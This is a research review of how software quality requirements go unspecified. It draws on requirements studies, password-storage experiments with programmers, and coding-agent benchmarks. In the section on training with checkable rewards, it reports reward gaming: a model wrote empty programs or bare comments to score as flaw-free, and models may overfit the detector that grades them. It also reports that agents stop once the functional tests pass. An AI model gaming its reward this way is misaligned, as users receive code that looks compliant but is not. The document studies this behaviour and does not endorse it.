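Finally, the agent may care about the unstated goal. Wang and Huang represent this with a number λ, which runs from 0, where the agent responds only to the principal's real goal, to 1, where it responds only to the evaluation. In the worked example, an agent with λ = 0.5 would maximise √f + 0.5√q, putting 8 units into function and 2 into quality. The resulting value would be 4.24, or 95 per cent of the best possible. At λ = 0.9, quality would get about a tenth of a unit and the value would fall to 3.46.

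Wang and Huang prove that an agent with any λ between 0 and 1 falls short of the ideal. They conclude that this distortion is unavoidable, but it can still be small. Their agent always uses its whole budget, so the proof covers diverting effort but not stopping early.

### Training models on rewards that a computer can check

Developers train many coding agents by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that rewards for code generation are generally based on functional correctness. In *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, the reward comes entirely from running tests.

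Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, came close to testing the multitask model directly. They trained the same models with a reward for passing functional tests, a reward for code in which an automatic detector found no flaws, or both. One set of 85 test tasks asked for database queries that an attacker might exploit. The results for their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, were:

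| Reward in training | Passes functional tests | No security flaw detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Function only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Security only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Function and security | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Rewarding the model only for working code nearly eliminated secure code. The training also lowered the share of code that was both working and secure, much as a bonus for speed leaves the homeowner worse off than a fixed wage. But on a second set of tasks, with a wider range of security flaws, the same training raised that share from 11 to 29 per cent, because the original model rarely wrote working code.

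The last row of the table is harder to explain by diversion. With the security reward added, the model succeeded functionally on only one fewer of the 85 tasks, so the two goals barely conflicted. The functional reward probably didn't distinguish safe code from unsafe code, and training gradually moved the model towards an unsafe way of writing queries that passed the tests.

Maintainability followed a different pattern. Yao and colleagues measured it with a tool that finds problems such as missing or inconsistent data types. Training on function alone barely changed the share of clean code, which went from 16 to 15 per cent. Rewarding both function and maintainability raised it to 92 per cent, with no loss of function.

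The smallest models sometimes did have to trade one goal for the other. On the wider set of security tasks, adding the security reward reduced functional success from 73 to 59 per cent in a model with half a billion parameters, but only from 78 to 76 per cent in the largest. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained three small models with an added score for general quality. Functional correctness rose or held steady in the two models with 3 billion parameters and fell from 0.31 to 0.22 in the one with 1 billion. Two small studies can't establish a trend, but the results would make sense if the scarce resource is the model's capacity to learn both goals at once.

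High scores on these measures may partly reflect a model learning to satisfy the detector. Yao and colleagues used the same detector for training and grading, so their 100 per cent is less impressive. This does not explain the fall to 6 per cent, because that model never trained on the detector. In Robeyns and Aitchison's study, people who compared pairs of solutions without knowing which model wrote them preferred the quality-trained model's code in 78.6 per cent of 159 comparisons. However, Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) compared techniques for improving code against sampling several answers and keeping the one that ranked best. Training-based techniques clearly beat sampling only on the issue counts that their own analysers computed.

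When the reward covers only quality, function suffers instead. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no flaws. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) therefore pairs its security reward with checks that the code keeps roughly its original length and structure.

Including security in the reward formula also cannot favour one program over another if they all get the same security score. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives function a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, but in its pilot evaluation the scanner found no problem in any program, so every program received full marks for security.

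Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of effort can help each other. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) added a reward for an agent's own verification work to the reward for correct code. The agent then solved 43.0 per cent of held-out tasks on its first attempt, compared with 39.6 per cent with the correctness reward alone. Verification is not one of the four qualities, but the result shows that rewarding a second activity need not make the first worse.

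Even the functional part of the reward can be misleading. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and found that 55 per cent of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Training on audited tasks raised scores on two other benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports similar gains on two of three benchmarks from removing tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match the tests. Better tests make the functional reward more accurate, but they don't reward a model for writing maintainable code.

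Kadam found that across thirteen current models, maintainability and security rise with capability, while efficiency does not. If training on tests always harmed quality, the most capable models might be expected to write the worst code. The gains in maintainability and security could come from good habits or from work on function that also improves quality. Developers may also reward quality directly in training. The trend alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

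### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They note that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, on which progress has been rapid. In their own first open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

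Training on checkable rewards would help explain such a gap, since developers can give models far more practice on tasks that a computer can score. But open-ended tasks may just be harder, and a few rejected papers cannot show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues also compare whole tasks, but a single coding task can include both verifiable and open-ended work. For example, making a login page accept email addresses is verifiable, while making it easy to change next year is largely open-ended. If their view also holds for the parts of a task, functional scores should improve faster than maintainability.

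### Predictions

The explanations predict different results when someone asks for a quality by name, or allows more time without asking for anything else.

| Why the quality is poor | If someone asks for it | If the worker only gets more time |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | It improves, and function does not suffer | No change |
| Diversion | It improves, but function gets worse | Most of the extra time goes to function |
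| Capability failure | It barely improves | Little change, unless time was the obstacle |

If the worker has good habits or has internalised the goal, quality should already be good before anyone asks for it, and asking should add little.

Asking a coding agent for secure code should barely affect how often its code works on an easy task, but should make it fail more often on a task it can only just complete. A model whose training ignored security may still know how to write secure code, in which case asking for it should make the code much more secure. If Kadam's pattern holds more widely, newer models should leave fewer security and maintainability problems when nobody asks, but not fewer performance problems. If maintainable code helps an agent with its own later work, the benefit should appear when the agent changes the code again, which a benchmark that ends at the first passing test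 can't measure.

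## How projects write down and test quality requirements

A system may lack a quality because nobody asked for it. Researchers have complained for decades that projects specify quality attributes poorly. The complaint covers different faults, such as never mentioning security, asking only for "high security", or setting a clear limit that nobody tests.

### Eleven industrial specifications

In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) examined 11 specifications from five companies, for systems in finance, railways, traffic management and other fields. Of the 1,841 requirements in these documents, the companies had labelled 346 (19 per cent) as non-functional, as quality requirements or as a particular quality such as security. The share ranged from 3 per cent in one railway specification to 40 per cent in another.

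Many entries contained several requirements, so the researchers split 97 of them into 337 separate requirements. They kept 117 entries as written and used only part of another 76. They dropped 56 that were either outside the study's scope, such as rules about the development process, or too vague to understand. This left 530 requirements.

Two of the researchers then classified each requirement on the list together. They recorded which quality it concerned, using the predecessor of ISO/IEC 25010, and whether it described the system's behaviour, such as reacting to every input within 10 milliseconds, or its representation, such as being written in Java.

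The researchers found that 75 per cent of the requirements described behaviour. For 52 per cent, the behaviour was visible from outside the system, so testers could have written ordinary system tests for them. Some were functions filed under the wrong heading, but when everything the researchers classed as functionality is left out, about 72 per cent of the remaining requirements still describe behaviour.

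Eckhardt and colleagues conclude that most "non-functional" requirements are not really non-functional, and that projects could handle many of them like any other requirement. This supports Glinz's point that a requirement's wording affects how projects can verify it. It also means that, at least for about half of these requirements, their nature doesn't excuse a lack of tests. The researchers had seen companies keep functional and non-functional requirements in separate documents, and acceptance tests run by an outside firm later failed.

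A requirement that describes behaviour can still take a lot of testing to confirm. The study counts a minimum average time between failures as visible behaviour. If the minimum is 10,000 hours and failures occur at a constant rate, testers who want 95 per cent confidence would need about 30,000 hours without a failure, which is more than three years on one machine.

The researchers also dropped requirements they couldn't understand, which probably makes the remaining ones look more testable than the full set. They did not report how many of the 530 set a measurable limit, so we can't tell from the study how often projects specify a quality precisely.

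The documents covered maintainability least, with 24 of the 530 requirements, compared with 104 for security. One of the 24 is that the architecture and programming "guarantee an easy and efficient maintainability", which gives a tester nothing to check. *GitReq* (2026), a dataset of requirements collected from the code-hosting site GitHub, has a similar imbalance, with 26 per cent concerning security, 24 per cent performance and 2 per cent maintainability. Its compilers selected texts partly by length, so these shares may not hold for open-source software in general.

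### A survey of 103 practitioners

Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) surveyed 103 practitioners for *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* to find out whether labelling a requirement as functional or quality changes how projects treat it. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, mailing lists and social networks. Of the respondents, 93 per cent had worked with requirements for more than three years, and 57 per cent worked for companies with over 2,000 employees.

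Most respondents (88 per cent) said their projects document quality requirements. Everyone on plan-driven projects said so, but only 77 per cent of those on agile projects did. These figures probably overstate how common the practice is across the industry, because people who follow a mailing list about requirements are likely to take more care over them than most. A respondent could also truthfully answer yes if their project had documented only a single availability target.

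Of the 91 respondents who document quality requirements, 85 per cent keep them apart from functional requirements, with separate labels or sections. Testing differed more between the two kinds than any other activity. One respondent wrote that testers can derive test cases quite easily from functional requirements but have no method for doing so from quality requirements. Another said that performance tests go to specialists who usually aren't on the project team. Some respondents thought that separating the two kinds produced more focused tests of particular qualities, while others said that it left some qualities untested.

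Respondents who separate quality requirements from functional ones said that qualities have a different nature, cut across functions, shape the system's architecture or need different methods of verification. Many also cited company practice or a customer's wishes, almost always without explaining the reason behind them. Eckhardt and colleagues did not find that projects suffered from mixing the two kinds, as they should if the technical reasons were sound, and concluded that many of the reasons rest on expectation rather than evidence. Both groups said that their approach made people more aware of quality.

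The finding is weaker than it sounds because only 14 respondents mixed the two kinds, and only five of them answered the question about drawbacks. One respondent who mixes them wrote that verification suffers as a result. The survey gives little reason to believe that separation helps, but it was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

### What interviews add

Eckhardt and colleagues summarise several earlier interview studies, whose findings are less encouraging. Borg and colleagues (2003) interviewed people at two Swedish software organisations and found that a focus on functions made quality requirements hard to elicit, and that projects often described them vaguely and sometimes ignored them. Svensson and colleagues (2009) interviewed practitioners working on embedded systems and found that projects often set no numerical targets for qualities, left qualities out of product planning,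 and dealt with them only as problems arose.

Ameller and colleagues (2012) interviewed 13 software architects, whose projects often did not document quality requirements. Where documents existed, they were not always precise and usually stopped matching the system. Yet the architects said their projects had mostly satisfied these requirements by the end, although they had validated only a few types.

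The architects may have been overconfident, since people who don't measure a quality can easily believe they have achieved it, or their teams may have delivered the qualities without writing them down. One survey respondent described security and performance as a "common sense background" that informs design and coding even when nobody documents or explicitly tests them. If every programmer at an online shop habitually keeps customers' input separate from database commands, the shop is protected against injection attacks whether or not a specification mentions them.

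Interviews can't settle which reading is right, because they record what people remember and believe. To measure neglect, researchers would have to examine the finished systems as well.

Counting tests doesn't rely on people's memory, but the counts are hard to interpret. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), only about 7 to 8 per cent of tests in open-source projects that build AI agents target non-functional requirements, and most of those concern security. Nobody knows whether that share is too low, because a single load test can check a response-time limit for a whole page, whereas a tax calculation may need hundreds of small tests.

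### Instruction files for coding agents

Teams can rely less on shared custom when a coding agent does the work. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) points out that an agent starts each session with no memory of the project. It can read the existing code, and it has picked up general habits in training, but someone has to tell it about anything else the team expects. Developers do this in instruction files, plain-text files with names such as AGENTS.md that the agent loads at the start of a session.

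Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 GitHub projects. Two people independently labelled a sample of 332 by topic, agreeing on 80 per cent of the labels, and a third resolved the disagreements. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active projects and found instruction files in 26 per cent. Zarzycki had an AI model label these files with the same topics, then corrected the totals because the model tended to assign too many labels.

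| Topic | Hand-labelled sample, 2025 | Corrected estimate, 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 76% of files | 67% (51–75) |
| Building and running the software | 63% | 49% (27–61) |
| Maintenance | 45% | 84% (55–100) |
| Security | 15% | 28% (22–33) |
| Performance | 15% | 15% (8–21) |
| User interface and experience | 9% | 20% (14–32) |

In both studies, most files do not mention security, performance or usability. The figures for security and usability were higher in 2026, but the two studies drew on different kinds of project, so the difference does not show that developers have become more careful. Some omissions are also harmless, since a small library that formats dates may need no advice about attackers.

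The exception is maintainability, which hardly appears in the industrial specifications but is covered in many instruction files. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) classified 65 files by hand in an older format used by the code editor Cursor, and found mostly advice on code quality, project structure and maintainability, with less on security. Specifications and instruction files probably differ because specifications often serve customers, who don't have to change the code, while the programmers who write instruction files will have to work with the code the agent produces.

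Developers also seem to write many rules in response to mistakes. Ghimire and Damian describe a study by Cai and colleagues, who analysed 7,310 rules for AI coding tools and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated architectural constraints as highly important, but the files contained mostly low-level rules about workflow and formatting. Developers said they changed rules mainly to correct errors the AI had made. If so, the files will tend to cover failures that developers notice, such as badly named functions, rather than ones they may never see, such as security holes.

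Zarzycki estimates that half of the files tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Rules for code review could require someone to check qualities that tests miss, but few do. Among 401 files with such rules, 20 per cent require reviewers to check correctness, 13 per cent architecture, simplicity or maintainability, 12 per cent security or privacy, and 6 per cent performance.

All these counts depend on recognising what a rule is for. Zarzycki found that 74 per cent of instructions give no reason, so someone sorting them by topic can miss one whose purpose is security, as with Glinz's login rule. When Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand, the AI models chose the same broad subject for only 43 to 50 per cent of them. The broad contrast between testing and security would hold even with many such errors, but small differences would not.

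### A written rule can be broken from the start

A system can fail to meet a requirement even after it has been written down. Ghimire and Damian tested this for dependency rules, which state which parts of a program may use which others. A shop might forbid the code for its web pages from using the database directly, so programmers can later replace the database without changing every page. A computer can check such a rule by analyzing the code, which makes it one of the easiest maintainability requirements to verify.

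Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules in instruction files, and the existing code broke 33 of them (18 per cent) on the day they were written. Older code was usually responsible, and nearly all of these rules stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian suggest that many rules describe an architecture the team wants but does not yet have. A team may reasonably write down a goal, but an agent then reads instructions that contradict the code.

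### What developers put in their prompts

Instruction files cover a whole project, but developers can also mention a quality when they assign a particular task. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with an AI coding assistant. Each engineer chose a task, such as letting users update their profiles. The task descriptions contained no security requirements.

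The researchers report that none of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it. A later passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out. Only two found security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code accepted whatever user ID came with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained.

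The study had too few participants to show how common this is. The stakes were also low, and one engineer said he would not have accepted the same result at work. But the interview should have made the engineers more likely to think of security, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they left it out of their prompts.

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined ordinary logs of programming conversations with ChatGPT and identified 102 cases in which security came up. ChatGPT had raised it first in 69 of them. An AI system can therefore supply a requirement that its user left out.

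### How well the evidence supports "chronically under-specified"

Projects do write down quality requirements. The eleven specifications contained hundreds, and most survey respondents said that their projects document them. The claim is better supported if it means that projects often describe these requirements vaguely and test them less than other requirements, or differently. The interview studies and the survey agree on this, but nearly all of their evidence is self-reported, and the document study did not measure precision.

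The evidence that developers leave quality requirements unstated is stronger for coding agents. In two separate counts, most instruction files had nothing about security or performance, and the engineers Bappy and colleagues observed did not add security requirements to their prompts. However, developers often cover maintainability in these files.

"Chronically" overstates the evidence. Similar complaints appear in studies from 2003 to 2026, but none of them followed the same projects or repeated the same measurement over that period. "Under-specified" also implies that projects wrote down less than they should have, but researchers counted what projects wrote without establishing what each system needed, or which of those needs the programmers would have met without being told.

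## Experiments with human programmers: people deliver what the task names

Researchers can find out what programmers deliver without a stated requirement by giving several programmers the same job, asking only some of them for a particular quality, and comparing the results. Counting the requirements in a document can't show this.

### Five teams with five objectives

Gerald Weinberg and E. L. Schulman published an early experiment of this kind in *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974). Five teams received the same requirements for a program, apart from one sentence that gave each team a different objective. Weinberg summarised the results in the opening of a later book, which its publisher, Dorset House, has put online:

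| The team's objective | Its rank on that objective |
|---|---|
| Use the least memory | 1 |
| Produce the clearest output | 1 |
| Write the clearest program | 1–2 |
| Write the fewest program statements | 1 |
| Spend the fewest hours programming | 1 |

Every team came first or close to first on its own objective but generally did worse on the others. For example, the fastest team did not write the shortest program, and the team with the shortest program did not use the least memory. Some of these conflicts are easy to understand, since shortening a program takes time and can make it harder to read.

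Ranks don't show how much each team gave up, because a team could come last on memory and still use only slightly more than the winner. But some of the differences were large. According to *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, by the software consultancy Construx, the largest program was five times the size of the smallest, and the slowest team took 2.6 times as long as the fastest. Construx cites these figures as evidence that programmers differ in productivity, but the teams had different objectives, so some of the spread probably came from their instructions.

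Differences in ability are also the obvious objection to the experiment. McConnell's *Origins of 10X* describes a 1981 review by B. A. Sheil, which found that programming studies of the period failed to control for them. With only one team per objective, a strong team could have won whatever its instructions were, but a team that was better all round should have won on several measures. If the extra sentence had made no difference, only one or two of the 120 ways to distribute five objectives among five teams would have matched teams to objectives this well. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, provided that Weinberg and Schulman assigned the objectives at random.

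Three of the objectives resemble quality attributes: memory use is part of performance, clear output helps usability, and a clear program is easier to maintain. Weinberg concluded that people are quite likely to get what they want if they say what it is, and quite unlikely to otherwise. The first half of that conclusion assumes that programmers can do what they are asked, but Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett (1999) point out in *The impact of goals on software project management* that people may make errors or lack the ability to reach a goal. These limits matter more for security, which often requires specialist knowledge.

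### Students who had to store passwords

A website should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, so that a thief who copies the database doesn't get the passwords. A hash is a scrambled version that the site can compare with a new login attempt but that nobody can practically turn back into the password. Before hashing, the site should add a random string called a salt to each password, so that identical passwords get different hashes and the thief can't look the hashes up in a table prepared in advance.

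The login page works just as well if the programmer skips both steps, so an ordinary functional check won't reveal the omission. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) studied whether developers skip them because they don't think about security or because the task is too hard. They gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a day to write the registration and login code for a social network. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use. Within each group, half worked with Spring, a framework with ready-made tools for storing passwords, and half with JSF, where they had to add their own.

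Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) report in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* that all ten students who had no instruction about security stored passwords as plain text. Of the ten who had such instruction, seven hashed the passwords, and five of those seven also added a salt.

Lack of knowledge can't explain the whole difference. Some students understood security well but did not apply what they knew. One said that he was aware of the good practice, "but the task didn't mention anything about that". Spring's tools didn't help students who never thought to look for them. Some students who knew very little about security also wrote secure code.

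*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, each paid €100. The 40 include 18 of the original 20 participants, so this isn't an independent repetition. Of the 20 students given no security instruction, 2 attempted a secure solution, but both gave up and handed in insecure code. Of the 20 who were given the instruction, 14 attempted a secure solution and 12 achieved some security.

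The researchers scored the security of solutions out of 7, with points for hashing, salting and details such as using a hash function slow enough to hinder guessing. Hallett and colleagues treat a score of 6 as industrial best practice. All but one of the successful students using Spring scored 6, whereas scores with JSF ranged from 2 to 6. Every student who succeeded had copied and pasted the security code. The instruction seems to have prompted them to look for a solution, and its security then depended largely on what they found.

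Of the 28 students whose code was insecure, 15 said they would have made it secure for a real employer, though that could be an excuse.

### Freelancers who believed the job was real

For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired freelancers online to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site, and 43 submitted usable results. They randomly varied whether the job description asked for secure password storage and whether it offered €100 or €200. They revealed the study only after the freelancers had finished and been paid, and at the end they raised the €100 payments to €200.

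If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, the supposed client asked for secure storage and waited for a new version. Eighteen freelancers received this request, including three whose job description had already included it. In the table, a solution counts as secure if it used any hash function, even a weak one.

| Secure solutions | Security not mentioned at first | Security requested at first |
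|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers, first submission | 4 of 22 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers, final submission | 15 of 22 | 14 of 21 |

The freelancers' first submissions resemble the students' work, although nearly all the freelancers believed a real company would use the code. One of the 43 suspected a study, and the effect of the request remains statistically significant without him. Most of the students who said they would have done better for an employer were therefore probably too optimistic. In a questionnaire afterwards, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code, so surveys in which developers describe their own habits deserve some suspicion.

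The last row of the table shows that about two-thirds of each group hashed the passwords once the client had asked for security. The first comparison may overstate the effect of asking, because less capable or less willing freelancers may have turned down the job when the offer mentioned security. Only 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the €100 job when it did, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. The later requests avoid this problem because they went to people who had already done the work. Of the 15 freelancers who first heard about security this way, 11 then hashed the passwords.

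Higher pay may have helped a little. Of the 22 freelancers offered €200, 11 made a secure first submission, compared with 6 of the 21 offered €100. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about ten people in each combination of pay and instructions, the study could detect only large effects.

Freelancers who were asked to add security took a median of about three hours. One called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, using a weak method. Another wanted €20 more. These results fit early stopping, because the freelancers evidently could have put in more effort. They are weaker evidence against diversion, because the researchers accepted only working submissions and so could not have recorded a loss of function.

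### Asking developers to write the specification themselves

A client who knows nothing about password storage may not think to ask for security. Hallett and colleagues tested whether developers would add it themselves if they had to plan first. They recruited 138 developers online, paid them £5 each, and asked them to write code, or an informal outline of it, for storing a password. 61 developers first had to write down how it should work, in any form they liked. The other 77 could start coding immediately. Neither group's instructions mentioned security.

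On the same 7-point scale, the developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 and the others 0.47. In the specification group, 44 per cent of solutions had at least some protection, compared with 34 per cent in the other group. Across both groups, 62 per cent of developers scored zero. Only two reached 6, and both had been asked to write a specification.

The difference is small and may not be real. The reported p-value is 0.024, but Hallett and colleagues made six comparisons between groups, and a simple correction for that would raise it to about 0.14. The two groups also differed less clearly than planned, since 43 of the 77 said they had written some kind of specification anyway, though some may have said so only because the researchers asked.

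A specification could help only if its author knew what to put in it, and none of the developers' specifications referred to a security standard. Many of the developers were also sure they had done well. One who scored 3 reported having worked as a software engineer for eight years and built authentication systems "hundreds of times". Another copied a plain-text example from a blog post with a warning further down never to store passwords that way.

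About a third of the developers who went straight to coding still protected the password in some way, a higher share than among the unprompted students or freelancers. Storing a password was their whole task, so they had no registration page to distract them. They could also write "hash" in an outline without having to implement it.

### Not being asked and not knowing how

These experiments contain clear cases of specification failure. One developer in the study by Hallett and colleagues stored the password as plain text. When the researchers then asked about possible threats, the developer said the best practice was to store a hash with a unique salt. The 11 freelancers who added hashing only when the client asked are similar cases, though some may have had to look up how to do it.

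Other cases look like failures of capability, where asking was not enough. Of the 43 freelancers, 14 never hashed the passwords. Eight of these used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters and can be reversed without a key. One of these eight thought the result would be "very tough to decrypt". The other six encrypted the passwords, so anyone who obtains the key can read them, and almost all of the six built the key from the website's name.

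Hashing alone was not enough either. Nine freelancers used MD5 without a salt, and MD5 is an old hash function so fast that a thief can try huge numbers of guesses. Only 11 of the 43 freelancers scored 6. The choice of tool again explained much of the difference in scores. The 12 who used bcrypt or PBKDF2, two methods designed for passwords, all scored 5 or 6, while the 17 who used other hash functions scored between 1 and 4.

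One freelancer whose instructions asked for security knew that Base64 was the wrong technique but submitted it anyway, citing lack of time. Explaining every failure as either "wasn't asked" or "couldn't do it" leaves out people who could have done better but decided it wasn't worth the effort. When an AI system writes insecure code despite a request for security, it is similarly unclear whether it couldn't do better or didn't make the effort.

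A completion condition that mentions security can also fail if the client knows too little to check it. The researchers played a client who knew little about security and accepted any password that looked scrambled in the database. Eight freelancers passed this check on their first attempt with Base64 or encryption, so the client never asked them for anything better.

### How far a password experiment generalises

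Paid freelancers also often left out security unless someone asked for it, so the result isn't limited to students or laboratories. It may still depend on the kind of job. A freelancer hired for a few days has no colleagues to review the code and won't have to deal with the consequences if the passwords are stolen a year later. Companies can catch plain-text passwords in a code review, which none of these experiments included.

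Hallett and colleagues' figures probably make professional developers look worse than they are. Most participants (78 per cent) reported little or no experience of cryptography, and one explained an answer by saying they did not know how to write code. Participants also received only five pounds, for a short exercise whose code nobody would run.

Password storage is also an unusual security problem because experts agree on what to do, free tools do it, and anyone who knows what to look for can check the result in the database and the code. That makes it easier to request and verify than protection against attacks nobody has thought of. If programmers often omit secure password storage, they probably omit less familiar protections too, but asking for "security" in general might help much less than asking for secure password storage did.

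The findings on security may not hold for other qualities. Programmers have their own reasons to keep code readable if they expect to work on it again, and they may notice a slow or confusing page while trying it out, but trying it out won't show them that a password is stored as plain text. Of the experiments here, only Weinberg and Schulman's varied requests for anything like maintainability, usability or performance, and it had just one team for each objective.

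## Benchmarks that leave security unstated: code that works but is not secure

The students who stored passwords as plain text were asked only for a working registration page. Researchers can run a similar experiment on coding agents by giving them tasks that describe only what the program should do, then attacking the result. Like SWE-bench, such a benchmark has hidden tests that check whether the code behaves correctly, but it also has a second hidden set that checks whether the finished program resists particular attacks.

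Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* on six leading models, with 450 tasks in seven programming languages. They cite Pearce and colleagues, who found in 2021 that about 40 per cent of the security-relevant code GitHub Copilot completed was vulnerable.

### From a real vulnerability to a task that never mentions it

Each scenario starts with a software project that had a security hole and the change that fixed it. Of the 150 scenarios, 115 come from publicly reported vulnerabilities. Five security experts wrote the other 35 from vulnerabilities in their companies' code, and all 35 are Java applications.

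Wu and colleagues remove the code that contained the vulnerability, and an AI agent writes a specification for its replacement. This agent sees the vulnerable version but never the fix, so it can't reveal the fix, and its instructions forbid any guidance on security. A second agent, which sees the fix, rewrites any clause that requires the vulnerable design or hints at the solution, so that every clause is true of both the vulnerable and the fixed versions. The experts then review each clause.

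A secure program and an insecure one can meet the same specification equally well. In one task, six models each had to write a service that attaches storage to a server by running a system command. The specification defines what the command must do, but not how the program should give it the locations that users have stored. Four models gave the command each location separately, as data. The other two joined everything into one line of text, so a malicious entry could add another command. All six versions passed the functional tests.

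Every scenario yields tasks of three sizes:

- In a function task, the agent fills gaps in existing files, with a median of 94 lines to write.
- In a file task, it writes whole files, with a median of 480 lines.
- In a repository task, it rebuilds a larger part of the project, with a median of 2,480 lines. In 68 of the 150 scenarios this means the whole project.

The agent can build and run the project while it works, but it has no internet access and can't see the project's history. When it stops, the grader runs the two hidden suites, one averaging about 11 functional tests and the other about 7 security tests. The security tests attack the running program and check what happens. The experts had to rewrite the suites for the public vulnerabilities because many of the existing security tests only searched the code for certain words.

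Wu and colleagues checked the suites by running them on versions of the program whose results they knew in advance:

| Version of the program | Functional suite | Security suite |
|---|---|---|
| Original code with the vulnerability | Must pass | Must fail |
| Original code with the fix | Must pass | Must pass |
| Vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments | No condition | Must fail |
| Code removed and nothing written | Must fail | Must fail |

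The comments test detects suites that pass solutions for containing the right words rather than for behaving correctly. The empty version matters because a program that does nothing resists many attacks. Wu and colleagues dropped seven scenarios in which the empty version passed a suite, and their main score counts only solutions that pass both suites.

### Most of the code worked, and most of it was insecure

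Each model tried each task once, at its highest setting for reasoning effort.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

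The order at the top means little, since Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6-Sol by only two tasks out of 450. The gap between the first two columns is large for every model. Functional score is also a poor predictor of how secure a model's working code is. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score but the lowest secure share. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the least working code, but the code that worked was as secure as GLM-5.3's.

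At least one model produced a working, secure solution for 198 of the tasks (44 per cent), but all six did so for only 19. Individual models were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 produced working, secure solutions at all three sizes in only 12 per cent of the scenarios, so avoiding a vulnerability once was weak evidence that it would avoid it again.

### Larger tasks and longer runs

Every model's functional success fell as tasks got larger. GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 94.0 per cent on function-level tasks to 84.7 per cent on repository-level tasks, but the share of its solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 20.0 to 30.7 per cent. That rise does not fit the idea that getting code to work uses up effort needed for security, which would predict less secure code on larger tasks.

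Wu and colleagues write that every model's joint score stayed flat or rose from the smallest tasks to the largest, but their figures show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 22.7 to 16.0 per cent and two other models fell slightly. These scores fell mainly because fewer of the solutions to the largest tasks worked. Among working solutions, the secure share was higher on repository tasks than on function tasks for five models, and about a percentage point lower for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

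This counts against diversion, but the surrounding code confounds the comparison. The code around a small gap belonged to the vulnerable version, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it leads agents to reproduce the original design. An agent that rebuilds a whole module can choose a safer design.

Longer runs didn't produce more secure code either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns, or steps of work, and had the highest joint score. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and scored lower. When Wu and colleagues compared solutions by the same model to tasks of the same size, secure ones generally took about as many turns as insecure ones. This fits the idea that agents stop once the functions work, in which case more time alone should make no difference. However, the agents chose when to stop, so the study doesn't show what they would have done if they had been made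 to keep working.

In one run, Kimi-K3 was given the task of importing settings from an uploaded archive, and it continued well past the first working version. It wrote its own checks, found that a damaged archive would appear to import successfully, fixed the problem and ended with 33 passing checks. None of those checks used a malicious file. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe setting of the same file-reading library and passed both test suites.

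### Policies that nobody stated

Models did best on memory safety, which means keeping a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. They produced working, secure code in 34.3 per cent of these attempts. The necessary check is often a single line that a careful programmer writes anyway.

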